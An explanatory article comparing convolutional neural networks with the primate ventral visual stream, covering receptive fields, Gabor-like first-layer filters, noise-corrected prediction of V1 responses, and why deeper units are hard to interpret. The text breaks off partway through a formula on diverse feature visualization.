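# Why the hidden features of convolutional networks are hard to explain, and how that limits them as models of biological vision

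## What are a convolutional network's features, and how is the visual cortex laid out?

A convolutional neural network is a program that takes in an image and outputs an answer, most often the name of the main object in the image. It passes the image through a stack of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. Engineers choose the form of that arithmetic, but the numbers in it, often tens of millions, come from training on example images. The design derives from research on the visual cortex of cats, and neuroscientists now use trained networks as models of how monkeys and people recognise objects.

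Anyone who uses a convolutional network would like to know what its parts respond to and why. This is fairly easy for the first layer, because its weights can be displayed as small images. These often resemble the patterns of light and dark that drive neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. In deeper layers, people can't interpret the images this method produces.

### Filters, channels, rectifiers and pooling

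The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, say 7 by 7. The program lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, and adds up the products and a constant (the bias). It then slides the filter along by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats until it has covered the image. The sums form a new grid, called a channel, with large values wherever the patch matched the filter.

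A layer has many filters and so produces many channels. Each filter in the next layer extends through all of them, so a 3×3 filter on top of 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Reusing each filter at every position keeps the number of weights manageable. On a 100×100 grey image, an element connected to every pixel needs 10,000 weights, while a 5×5 filter needs 25.

A unit is an output channel, or that channel at one image position. Many papers call units "neurons", which can cause confusion with brain cells. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, either in one unit or across several.

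After the weighted sum comes the rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative value by zero. For channel *k* at position (*x*, *y*) the whole step is

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{i,j,c} w_k(i,j,c)\,h_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where *h* holds the incoming channels *c*, *w* the weights and *b* the bias. The rectifier looks trivial, but depth depends on it. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without some such nonlinearity a hundred layers could do no more than one.

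Pooling shrinks the grids. Max pooling takes a small block of positions in one channel, say 3 by 3, and keeps only the largest value. This makes the output less sensitive to small shifts, because the largest value often stays the same when the pattern that a filter matches moves by a pixel or two.

The weights are set by training. Engineers start with random values, show the network an image that a person has labelled "dog", and compare the network's scores for all the categories with the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out which small change to each weight in every layer would have reduced the error, and the program makes those changes. The errors fall over millions of repetitions. Nobody specifies what the units in the layers between image and answer (the hidden layers) should detect. They come to respond to whatever helped reduce the error.

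### How much of the image a unit covers

A unit's receptive field, a term from physiology, is the part of the image that can affect the unit. Receptive fields are larger in deeper layers, and their size is easy to work out by hand.

Take a first layer with 7×7 filters and a stride of 2. Each unit covers 7 pixels across, and neighbouring units in a channel sit 2 pixels apart. A 3×3 pooling step then combines three neighbours in each direction. The outer two each add 2 pixels to the span, which makes 7 + 2 + 2 = 11. If the pooling also has a stride of 2, its outputs sit 4 pixels apart, so a 3×3 filter on top of them covers 11 + 4 + 4 = 19. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for layers with filter width *k* and stride *s*:

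$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

In the example, this is 1 + 6 + 2·2 + 2·4 = 19. Each stride multiplies the contributions of all the layers above it, so receptive fields soon become large. Araujo and colleagues calculate 195 pixels for the last convolutional stage of AlexNet, the network that made the approach famous in 2012, and 483 for ResNet-50, from 2015. The usual input image is 224 pixels wide, so in ResNet-50 any pixel can in principle affect a late unit.

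The pixels in a unit's receptive field do not influence it equally. When two filters of width 3 are stacked with stride 1, the upper unit covers five pixels in a row, and the number of paths from each pixel to the unit is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. In two dimensions, the central pixel has nine paths and a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre as a Gaussian, and that the region with meaningful influence fills only a fraction of the calculated receptive field. Anyone comparing a unit's receptive field with a neuron's should check which of the two sizes is meant.

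### From the retina to inferior temporal cortex

In primates, object recognition depends on a chain of cortical areas called the ventral stream. Signals leave the retina, pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and enter the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex. From there they go on to V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) reviews evidence that each area starts to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before, and that a first wave of image-specific activity reaches much of IT about 100 milliseconds after light hits the eye. That leaves little time for signals to travel up and down the chain repeatedly, which is the main reason for taking a one-way network seriously as a model of fast recognition.

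Receptive fields also grow along this chain. Three studies that DiCarlo and colleagues cite found average receptive fields in IT of 10, 16.5 and 24.5 degrees of visual angle, with sizes varying widely between neurons. A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. V1, V2 and V4 each contain an orderly map of the visual field, while IT has at most a crude one.

The neurons' preferred stimuli also change from area to area. In the textbook picture, which *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* repeats, V1 neurons respond to short oriented edges, V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's boundary, and IT neurons to more complex shapes. The description of IT is vaguer because it is hard to identify what an IT neuron responds to. DiCarlo and colleagues show one that responded strongly to roughly a tenth of 213 pictures of objects, and those pictures had nothing obvious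 in common. They describe this as typical. Yet a simple weighted sum over a few hundred such neurons is enough to tell which object is present, even when its position and size change.

The one-way ladder is a simplification, because each area also sends connections back to the ones below it, and neurons within an area connect with each other. Hassanpour, Merlin and colleagues (2024), in *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, traced which V1 neurons feed small patches of V2. They note that the circuits that make receptive fields more complex along the stream remain unidentified. *Concurrent category-selective neural activity across the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a 2026 paper on human recognition, describes it as disputed whether recognition works as a hierarchy at all beyond the early areas.

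### Simple cells, complex cells and the neocognitron

The hierarchical view of the visual cortex began with Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They recorded from 303 single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen, and sorted the cells into two kinds.

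Hubel and Wiesel called 233 of the cells simple, though they studied 117 of these mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some might not have proved simple on closer study. The receptive field of a simple cell has adjacent regions with straight borders, some where light raises the cell's firing and others where light lowers it. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, and you can predict the response to other shapes from a map of the regions. A cell with a narrow excitatory strip responds best to a slit of light that just fills the strip, and tilting the slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees can abolish the response.

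The other 70 cells were complex cells, which also required a particular orientation but were much less sensitive to exact position. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere along a stretch of about 16 degrees, provided the light was on the left, but did not respond when light covered the whole field. Maps made with small spots of light did not predict this behaviour.

Hubel and Wiesel then proposed a wiring scheme. If several LGN cells with small, round receptive fields arranged in a row all excite one cortical cell, that cell (a simple cell) will prefer a slit along the row. If several simple cells with the same orientation but staggered positions all excite another cell (a complex cell), that cell will respond to an edge of that orientation at any of those positions. They warned that the scheme was tentative and not to be taken literally. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, later modellers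 treated the simple cell as an AND, which requires all the inputs along the row together, and the complex cell as an OR, which responds to input from any of the staggered positions.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a working program in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). He reasoned that a network able to recognise patterns as people do would be a strong clue to the brain's mechanism, which experiments alone seemed unlikely to reveal. His network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. An S-cell detects a pattern at one place, and a C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does. S-cells in a group share the same input weights at shifted positions, so when one learns, the program copies the change to the rest. Cells in each successive stage cover more of the input, and each C-cell in the last stage covers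 all of it. After repeated exposure to a set of unlabelled patterns, the network responded to each one with only one top-level C-cell, wherever the pattern appeared.

The S-layer is what we now call convolution, and the C-layer is pooling. Fukushima acknowledged that some complex cells receive direct input from the LGN, contrary to his scheme, and that nobody knew whether real synapses could keep their weights matched across positions. His successors kept the architecture and replaced the learning rule with backpropagation on labelled images. From 2012, with faster computers and bigger image collections, these networks came close to human accuracy at naming objects. At nearly the same time, according to *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023), neuroscientists began to find that these networks were the best available predictors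 of activity in the ventral stream.

Some of the similarity between the network and the cortex is therefore by design. Growing receptive fields and the alternation of matching and pooling came from Hubel and Wiesel, while training sets the contents of the filters.

### Predicting a neuron, and scoring the prediction

The simple cell has a standard mathematical description, the linear-nonlinear model. It consists of one filter *w* over the image *x* followed by a fixed nonlinear function *f*, such as a threshold:

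$$\text{response}=f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

A first-layer unit of a convolutional network has exactly this form, with the rectifier as *f*. A model of a complex cell has to combine the outputs of several such subunits, and *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* notes that these subunits are harder to recover from recordings.

DiCarlo and colleagues judged that the linear-nonlinear model could account for most early visual responses if divisive normalisation was added, in which the activity of neighbouring neurons scales down a neuron's response. Beyond V1, the model soon explained much less. Such models can be stacked, but the number of possible stacks grows very quickly, and so does the amount of recording needed to choose between them. In 2012 they could not tell whether the stacked model was wrong for IT or whether they had too little data to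 fit it. A trained convolutional network avoids this shortage because its weights are learned from labelled photographs, which are plentiful.

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts a neuron's responses by the share of variance explained, *r*², which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the responses and 0 when the two are unrelated. But the same image shown twice evokes different numbers of spikes, and a model whose only input is the image cannot predict the difference. Researchers therefore show each image several times, estimate how much of the variation repeats, and score the model on that part alone, which gives the noise-corrected explained variance.

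Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, give a clean version. Let *d* be the model's prediction for each of *m* images and *e* the neuron's average response over *n* showings, both measured from their own means, and let *s*² be the variance between showings divided by *n*. Then

$$\hat r^2=\frac{\big(\sum_i d_i e_i\big)^2-s^2\sum_i d_i^2}{\sum_i d_i^2\,\sum_i e_i^2-(m-1)\,s^2\sum_i d_i^2}$$

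With *s*² set to zero, this is the ordinary *r*². Noise increases the denominator far more than the numerator, so the uncorrected score is too low. In a simulation with moderate noise and 362 images, each shown four times, the model that generated the data scored 0.67 on average without the correction and 1.00 with it.

The choice of correction can substantially change a model's score. Pospisil and Bair compared the published methods on simulated neurons. One method, which they credit to Yamins and colleagues, who helped start comparing networks with monkey cortex, gave an average of 1.04 for a model that actually explained half the variance. They also found that up to about 40 per cent of the neurons in some modern data sets were too noisy to be much use for judging any model. Corrected scores from different laboratories are not necessarily comparable.

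### Three things that "explaining a unit" can mean

Suppose a unit in a middle layer responds strongly to photographs of car wheels. We could explain what makes it respond, which includes wheels and might, on further testing, include clock faces and dinner plates. We could also explain how it computes its response from its inputs, for instance by adding the responses of channels for curved edges that lie in a ring and subtracting those of channels for straight edges. Or we could explain how the rest of the network uses its output. For instance, later layers might add it to the score for "car" and subtract it from the score for "boat".

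Having one of these does not give you the others. Two units might respond to the same thousand photographs, one because of the round outline and the other because of the texture of the tyre, and you would need an image with only one of those properties to tell them apart. Or a unit might respond reliably to wheels while the weights leading out of it are all close to zero, so the network does not use it.

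Hubel and Wiesel distinguished between what stimulus drives a cell, how the cell computes its response, and what the rest of the brain does with that response. They found the effective stimulus for complex cells by trial and error, and noted the risk of describing it as more or less complicated than it was. To learn how a cell computes its response, they thought one would ideally find the cell's properties and then examine every cell that projects to it, but they considered this hopeless in the cortex with the methods of the day. They only speculated about how the rest of the brain uses complex cells, suggesting that cells further on might use them to recognise a shape regardless of its position.

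A network's weights are all stored in a file, so anyone can compute a unit's exact response to any image. But the weights don't give us a description of the unit that is short enough to keep in mind and use, because there can be several hundred of them, on channels that nobody has explained either.

A neural prediction score measures how closely a model's output matches recordings of neurons, so a network can score well while all three questions about its units remain open. Kar and DiCarlo ask that a model of the mechanisms behind object recognition make predictions other scientists can reproduce, predict behaviour, have parts that map onto the brain, and predict neural responses. They leave out compactness and ease of explanation, on which they say the field does not agree. By their criteria, a network can be a good model of the ventral stream even if nobody can explain any of its hidden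 units.

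## Why do the filters of the first layer resemble cells in V1?

Each weight in a first-layer filter multiplies the value of one colour at one pixel, so the weights can be displayed as a small colour picture. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, a copy of the filter gives the largest weighted sum, so the picture also shows the patch that activates the unit most strongly. You can see from the picture what the unit responds to and how it computes the response, but not what later layers do with the result.

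*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced AlexNet, shows all 96 of the network's first-layer filters, each 11 pixels square. Many were striped patches with various orientations and stripe widths, and others were coloured blobs. The network ran on two graphics processors that exchanged little data, and in every training run the filters on one processor were nearly colourless while those on the other were mostly coloured. Researchers have since found striped filters and colour-contrast filters in the first layers of many other networks. The striped ones usually come in pairs with opposite signs, presumably because a rectified unit outputs zero for the reverse of its preferred pattern.

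### The Gabor function

Physiologists had used the same kind of striped patch to describe simple cells since about 1980. A Gabor function is a sinusoidal grating that fades out under a Gaussian envelope. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, uses this form:

$$h(x',y')=A\,\exp\Big(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f x'+\phi)$$

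$$x'=(x-x_0)\cos\theta+(y-y_0)\sin\theta,\qquad y'=-(x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The second line moves the origin to the centre of the receptive field, (*x*₀, *y*₀), and rotates the axes by the angle *θ*, so that *x*′ runs across the stripes and *y*′ along them. *A* is the strength. The spatial frequency *f* is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle, and the two widths *σ* set how far the patch extends across and along the stripes. The phase *φ* sets where the stripes fall under the envelope. With *φ* = 0, there is a light strip in the middle with a dark strip on each side, and the cell responds best to a bar. With *φ* = π/2, one side is light and the other dark, and the cell responds best to an edge.

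A typical macaque cell a little away from the centre of gaze prefers about 4 cycles per degree, which puts neighbouring light and dark stripes an eighth of a degree apart. The product *σₓf*, the width of the envelope times the spatial frequency, measures how many cycles fit under the envelope, whatever the size of the receptive field. When the product is near zero, the receptive field is a round blob, and larger values give more stripes.

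Gabor functions fit the maps of recorded simple cells well. Jones and Palmer (1987) fitted one to the map of each simple cell in a sample from the cat, and the remaining error was statistically indistinguishable from random noise. A companion paper, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987), *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, covers 36 simple cells. Ringach then mapped simple cells in anaesthetised macaques by showing random gratings in quick succession and finding which ones tended to precede a spike. An eye movement of a thirtieth of a degree would have corrupted a map, so he discarded 37 of his 107 measurements. Gabor functions described the remaining 70 well, and their shapes ranged from blobs to patches with several stripes, much as in the cat.

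Gabor functions also come as close as possible to being precise about both the position of a pattern and its spatial frequency, which no filter can do perfectly. Jones and Palmer concluded that evolution had found an optimal way of sampling images. But Mély and Serre point out in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex* that derivatives of a Gaussian also fit simple cells very well, so the good fit doesn't single out the Gabor function. All these studies fitted the map of a cell, which is a linear summary of its behaviour, and a good fit to the map doesn't show how well the map predicts the cell's response to a photograph.

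### Oriented filters from ten photographs

Networks trained to name objects end up with first-layer filters similar to cells in a cat's V1. In *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) argued that the efficiency of an image code depends on the images it encodes, and he tested codes made of Gabor-like filters on scenes with trees, rocks and bushes. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, Olshausen and Field (1996) used a program that learned its filters from natural images.

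They treated an image patch *I* as a sum of small pictures *u*ᵢ, called basis functions, each multiplied by a coefficient *a*ᵢ. The basis functions stay the same from image to image and the coefficients change. The program minimises

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i u_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\Big(\frac{a_i}{c}\Big)$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, with *λ* setting its weight and *c* a fixed scale. One choice for *S* was log(1 + *x*²), which gives a smaller penalty when a few large coefficients replace many moderate ones with the same sum of squares. With *c* = 1, *S* totals 2 log 2, or 1.39, for two coefficients of 1, but only log 3, or 1.10, for a single coefficient of 1.41. A code in which few coefficients are active at once is called sparse.

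For each patch, the program finds the best coefficients with the basis functions held fixed. After every 100 patches, it adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the error. Olshausen and Field trained 192 functions on patches of 16×16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, which they had first filtered to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the functions were localised and striped, each with its own orientation and scale. Their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields of real simple cells.

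The result depended on the sparseness of the code and the edges in the photographs, and the procedure made no reference to objects, labels or neurons. Olshausen and Field compared their method with principal components analysis, which finds the patterns along which the patches vary most and uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. Its components spread over the whole patch, and most don't resemble any known cortical cell. They also look the same when the training images have the frequency content of photographs but scrambled phases, which destroys the edges.

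Sparse coding isn't the only algorithm that produces such filters. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, ran five different learning algorithms on the same ten scenes and got localised striped filters from all of them. They had picked algorithms already known to produce Gabor-like filters, which makes the agreement less surprising. Still, we can't infer from the likeness which algorithm the cortex uses, if it uses any of them. They also imitated an experiment in which kittens wore goggles that passed mainly one orientation, after which far more of the kittens' V1 cells than normal preferred that orientation. All five algorithms showed the same bias when some of their training images had gone through simulated goggles. This is good evidence that visual input shapes the filters in animals as well as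 in programs.

The filters match V1 cells less well in detail. Ringach compared his 70 cells with the filters from sparse coding and from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent outputs. Both methods produced filters with too many stripes and almost none of the round blobs that are common in monkey V1. All five algorithms in Saxe and colleagues' study also failed to produce the blobs. Ringach thought it premature to reject the theories, because their filters depend on how one prepares the images and on the exact algorithm. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) later reported a simulated network of spiking neurons that reproduces the full range of shapes. So many methods seem to produce the general Gabor form, but the exact mixture of shapes depends on the method.

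### The same filters without the right labels

A convolutional network learns from labels, with no explicit penalty for codes in which many units are active. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) tested whether the first-layer filters look as they do because they help to recognise objects, and found that this is not the reason.

One study measured how strongly a layer's filters respond, on average, to each principal component of image patches, and called the result the energy profile. For photographs, these components run from slow changes in brightness to fine stripes. Random filters have a flat profile. After training, the profile has a hump at intermediate spatial frequencies, and it is nearly the same whichever random weights the network started from (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99). The profiles of two different architectures, VGG and ResNet, also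 closely matched (0.80 to 0.92).

Chowers and Weiss then froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the rest. The accuracy of deep networks hardly changed, so the task doesn't require a hump in the profile. They also trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise. The resulting profile correlated at 0.90 or more with the profile from true labels.

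They explain this with a simplified network, which has one layer of filters, no rectifier and an average over all positions. If *p*ᵢ is the strength of component *i* in the training patches, *η* the size of each training step and *t* the number of steps, the filters' response to that component is, apart from a remnant of the starting weights, proportional to

$$e_i\propto\frac{\big|1-(1-\eta p_i^2)^t\big|}{p_i}$$

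Early in training the response is roughly proportional to *p*ᵢ, so the filters respond most strongly to the coarse patterns that dominate photographs. After very many steps the numerator approaches 1 for every component and the response becomes 1/*p*ᵢ, which is largest for the fine patterns that are weakest in photographs. In between, the hump moves from coarse to fine patterns. The formula does not include labels, and it assumes that they are uncorrelated with any single component of a patch. Chowers and Weiss confirmed that these correlations were close to zero in two sets of real photographs. The formula also fits the profiles of ordinary networks such as VGG and ResNet.

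*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion earlier. It proved that, for idealised images and random labels, the first-layer weights align with the principal components of the data. Maennel and colleagues observed the same alignment with real photographs and real labels. Their intuition is that real labels make little difference to this layer because a patch of 3×3 pixels contains almost no information about whether the picture shows a dog.

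These two results explain which stripe widths a first layer prefers, but not why each filter looks like a Gabor. Mixing the filters by a rotation would ruin their individual shapes but leave the energy profile unchanged. Olshausen and Field didn't get localised filters from pairwise correlations either. The shape of each filter probably also depends on the edges in photographs.

In networks with very small first filters, such as VGG, you can't see the likeness to early vision by inspecting the filters one by one. VGG's first filters are 3 pixels wide and have 27 weights each. They can hold a single edge or a bar between two flanks, but not several stripes under a smooth envelope, so a printed filter looks like a few coloured squares. You can still see the likeness in the energy profile of the whole layer, which peaks at medium spatial frequencies, where people are also most sensitive.

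So the resemblance to V1 is weak evidence about the rest of a network. Even if a network's upper layers worked nothing like the cortex, its first-layer filters would still resemble simple cells, because photographs contain edges and are dominated by coarse patterns, and any system that learns from photographs is exposed to these statistics. Natural images also contain corners and textures that a brain and a network could both learn to detect, so shared statistics might produce similarities in higher layers too. But those similarities would have to be tested area by area, because a match at the first layer doesn't show that they exist.

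### How well V1 can be predicted

Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, tested the Gabor picture of V1 more stringently than fitting maps does. They recorded from V1 in two awake macaques that kept their gaze on a spot while 1,450 natural photographs, and textures made from them, appeared for 60 milliseconds each. They kept the 166 of 262 neurons for which the image accounted for at least 15 per cent of the variation in response. They then measured how well various models predicted the number of spikes between 40 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, on images that had not been used to fit them. The scores are explained variance, corrected for noise.

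| Model of V1 | Score |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, then a nonlinearity | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| Network trained on the neurons, one convolutional layer | 34.5% |
| Bank of Gabor filters with complex-cell terms | 45.6% |
| Network trained on the neurons, three convolutional layers | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% |

VGG-19 is a network with 16 convolutional layers that other researchers had trained to name objects in photographs. Cadena and colleagues kept its weights fixed and fitted, for each neuron, only a weighted sum of one layer's outputs followed by an exponential. The fifth layer scored highest, and scores fell steadily in the layers before and after it. The fitting procedure also made a large difference. Each neuron needed more than 25,000 weights, and without penalties to keep most of them near zero, the best layer's score fell from 52 to 33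 per cent.

The single linear filter did worst, even though the same kind of model gives maps that a Gabor function fits almost perfectly. The filter gives a fair summary of where light excites or inhibits the cell, but it misses most of the cell's response to a photograph. The Gabor bank did far better because it included complex cells and could combine many filters for each neuron.

The fifth layer's advantage is partly due to size, so it does not necessarily mean that V1 lies five processing steps from the image. A first-layer unit in VGG-19 covers 3 pixels, which at the scale Cadena and colleagues used is less than a tenth of a degree. By the receptive-field formula from the previous section, a fifth-layer unit covers 24 pixels, or about 0.7 degrees, which is close to the size of the recorded receptive fields. When they rescaled the images, the best layer shifted towards whichever one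 had units that matched the recorded receptive fields in size. The fifth layer at the original scale still did best, but the fourth layer with smaller images came close.

The networks trained directly on the neurons give firmer support, because their filters were not fixed in advance for another task. Their performance rose with depth up to three layers, and further layers added nothing. V1 therefore does more than a first-layer filter bank can, although the margin over the Gabor bank was only 4 to 6 points. The best model still left almost half of the predictable variation unexplained.

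Cadena and colleagues also tested whether the deeper models help more with some kinds of neuron than others. They showed Gabor patches to their model of each neuron to find whether the neuron behaved like a simple or a complex cell, and how narrowly it was tuned to orientation. Neither property predicted how much the deeper models improved on the Gabor bank. The bank therefore seems to lack something that most V1 neurons share.

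Some V1 neurons don't seem to fit the Gabor description. In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017) trained a small network to predict the responses of 355 macaque V1 neurons, then used it to generate images that should drive particular neurons. Their examples from the best-predicted neurons include one that prefers a Gabor patch, one that prefers a spot with a contrasting surround, and two that prefer textures spread over much of the image. These preferences are hypotheses about the cells, because they come from a model trained and tested on only 270 photographs, and the study didn't show the generated images to a monkey.

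### What a first-layer filter lacks

A first-layer unit corresponds at best to a simple cell. If you swap light and dark in its preferred stimulus, the weighted sum turns negative and the rectifier outputs zero, whereas a complex cell responds equally to both versions. Mély and Serre describe the standard explanation for the complex cell's response, the energy model. It squares and adds the outputs of two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter cycle in phase. As a grating drifts across the receptive field, one filter's output varies as the cosine of the grating's position and the other's as the sine. Since cos² + sin² = 1, the sum of their squares stays constant. Networks can approximate this in the second layer by adding first-layer units with similar orientations and opposite signs.

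Another missing piece is divisive normalisation. In simplified form it is

$$y=\frac{d}{k+\sum_j u_j}$$

where *d* is the neuron's own drive, *u*ⱼ the activity of neighbour *j*, and *k* a constant that prevents division by zero. Say the drive and the pool's total are both 10 and *k* is 1. The response is 10/11, or 0.91. Doubling the contrast doubles both numbers and gives 20/21, or 0.95, so the response barely moves. A rectified unit with no bias would double its output. Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, give normalisation a part in how V1 receptive fields develop as well. Cadena and colleagues name it as a leading candidate for what the Gabor bank lacks, but they could not test it, because nobody had yet learned the right pool of neighbours from responses to natural images. AlexNet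 did include a hand-set form of normalisation after its first layer, and many later designs left it out.

A first-layer unit's response depends only on the pixels under its filter, while a V1 neuron's response also depends on what surrounds its receptive field. Neighbouring neurons tuned to the same orientation suppress each other, so a vertical bar among other vertical bars produces a weaker response than the same bar among horizontal ones. A feedforward network also lacks the feedback that V1 gets from higher areas.

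### What V1 is for

According to Olshausen and Field's theory, V1's purpose is to represent images efficiently. Ringach suggested that simple cells may not serve to produce a full representation of the image, which would explain why theories that assume this goal get the shapes of receptive fields slightly wrong. Cadena and colleagues best predicted V1 responses with a network trained to name objects, and they note that V1 clearly serves many other tasks.

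Zhaoping (2026), in *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?*, argues that researchers have known for decades what V1 neurons respond to, but not what the area is for. On this account, one of its main functions is to select where the eyes look next. Surround suppression leaves the strongest response at whatever differs from its neighbours, such as a single tilted bar among upright ones, and the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem that helps control eye movements, directs the eyes there. When monkeys searched for such a bar, they looked at it sooner on trials in which V1's first response to it was stronger. Damage to V1 abolishes visually guided eye movements for weeks. An item also attracts the eyes when it differs from its neighbours only in which eye sees it, a difference that people can't consciously report and that few neurons beyond V1 seem to encode.

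Zhaoping also proposes that most visual information is lost on the way out of V1, and that higher areas then send signals back to retrieve details, mainly about the centre of gaze. If so, a network that turns a whole image into a label in one pass leaves out much of what V1 does, however closely its filters resemble simple cells.

At least one result counts against the account of eye movements. A study in monkeys found that signals marking a conspicuous item appeared in the superior colliculus after about 65 milliseconds and in V1 only after about 139, but they should appear in V1 first if the colliculus gets them from there. Zhaoping thinks replication studies will have to settle the matter.

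## Why can the deeper filters not be read in the same way?

A first-layer filter of 7×7 pixels has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights, one for each colour at each pixel. A second-layer filter might cover 5×5 positions in 64 channels, which makes 1,600 weights. Each of these multiplies the output of a first-layer channel at one position, not a pixel value. If the weight for channel 17, two positions to the right of the centre, is large and positive, the filter's response rises when channel 17 is active there. To relate that to the image, you have to know what channel 17 responds to, and the same is true of the other 63 channels.

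You can't display such a filter as a single picture either, because it has 64 numbers at each point and a screen mixes only three colours. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut that compresses the 64 channels into three and displays those as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures have clear spatial patterns, so they are a quick check that the unit has learned something, but they show very little about what the unit does.

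Combining the pictures of the 64 first-layer filters into a picture of a second-layer filter can fail completely because of the network's rectifiers. To combine them, you multiply the picture for each of the second-layer filter's 1,600 weights by that weight, shift it to the right position, and add up the results. Without rectifiers, the sum would be a filter of 11×11 pixels (with a stride of 1) that computes exactly what the two layers compute, and the same method would work at any depth.

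### Two filters that cancel

A simple example is a network that applies two first-layer filters, [1, −1] and [−1, 1], to a two-pixel image, rectifies each output, and adds the results in a later unit.

| Image | Output of [1, −1] | Output of [−1, 1] | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later unit responds whenever the two pixels differ, whichever is brighter. But adding the two filters in pixel space, as in the trick above, gives [0, 0], a blank picture, even though the unit responds strongly to half of these images.

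No other picture would do better, because no single filter with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, a bias *b* and a rectifier can reproduce the table. The image (0, 0) would have to give 0, so *b* couldn't be positive. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have to give 1, so both weights would equal 1 − *b*. The image (1, 1) would then give *b* + 2(1 − *b*) = 2 − *b*, which is at least 2, when it should be 0.

The unit does have a correct template for any one image. For (1, 0) it is [1, −1], because only the first filter is active, and for (0, 1) it is [−1, 1]. The template depends on which rectifiers are on, and a second-layer unit with 1,600 rectified inputs can have an enormous number of on-off patterns.

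Trained networks have units like this. Voss and colleagues describe one in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, that responds to the boundaries of objects. Some of its inputs come from units that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Some of these units prefer the texture on the left and others on the right. When Voss and colleagues multiplied the weights through to an earlier layer, the contributions from the two kinds of unit cancelled. As a result, a fine-texture unit two layers back seemed to have no influence on the boundary unit, although it can strongly raise or lower its response.

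Multiplying the weights through the layers sometimes helps. Another fifth-layer unit gets its strongest inputs from several units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The multiplied weights show that these connections together test for the absence of colour in the centre. But you can't tell from the product of the weights whether it helps explain a given unit.

### Why one best image is not enough

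The two-pixel unit is a crude version of a complex cell. Its response is invariant to swapping light and dark, meaning that it stays the same or nearly the same. A description of such a unit has to include both the pattern that drives it and the changes that don't affect its response.

Activation maximization optimizes an image to drive a chosen unit strongly, and it usually yields only one image at a time. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, explain why this hides invariance. If a complex cell adds up several simple cells with different phases slightly unevenly, one phase gives the largest response, even though every phase gives more than 80 per cent of that maximum. The optimization will find that one phase and return a single Gabor patch, the same sort of image it would return for a simple cell.

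They therefore optimized several images *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the same unit at once, and rewarded the images for being different. The program maximises

$$L=\sum_{i} y(x_i)+\alpha\sum_{i}\log P(x_i)+\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(x_i,x_j)$$

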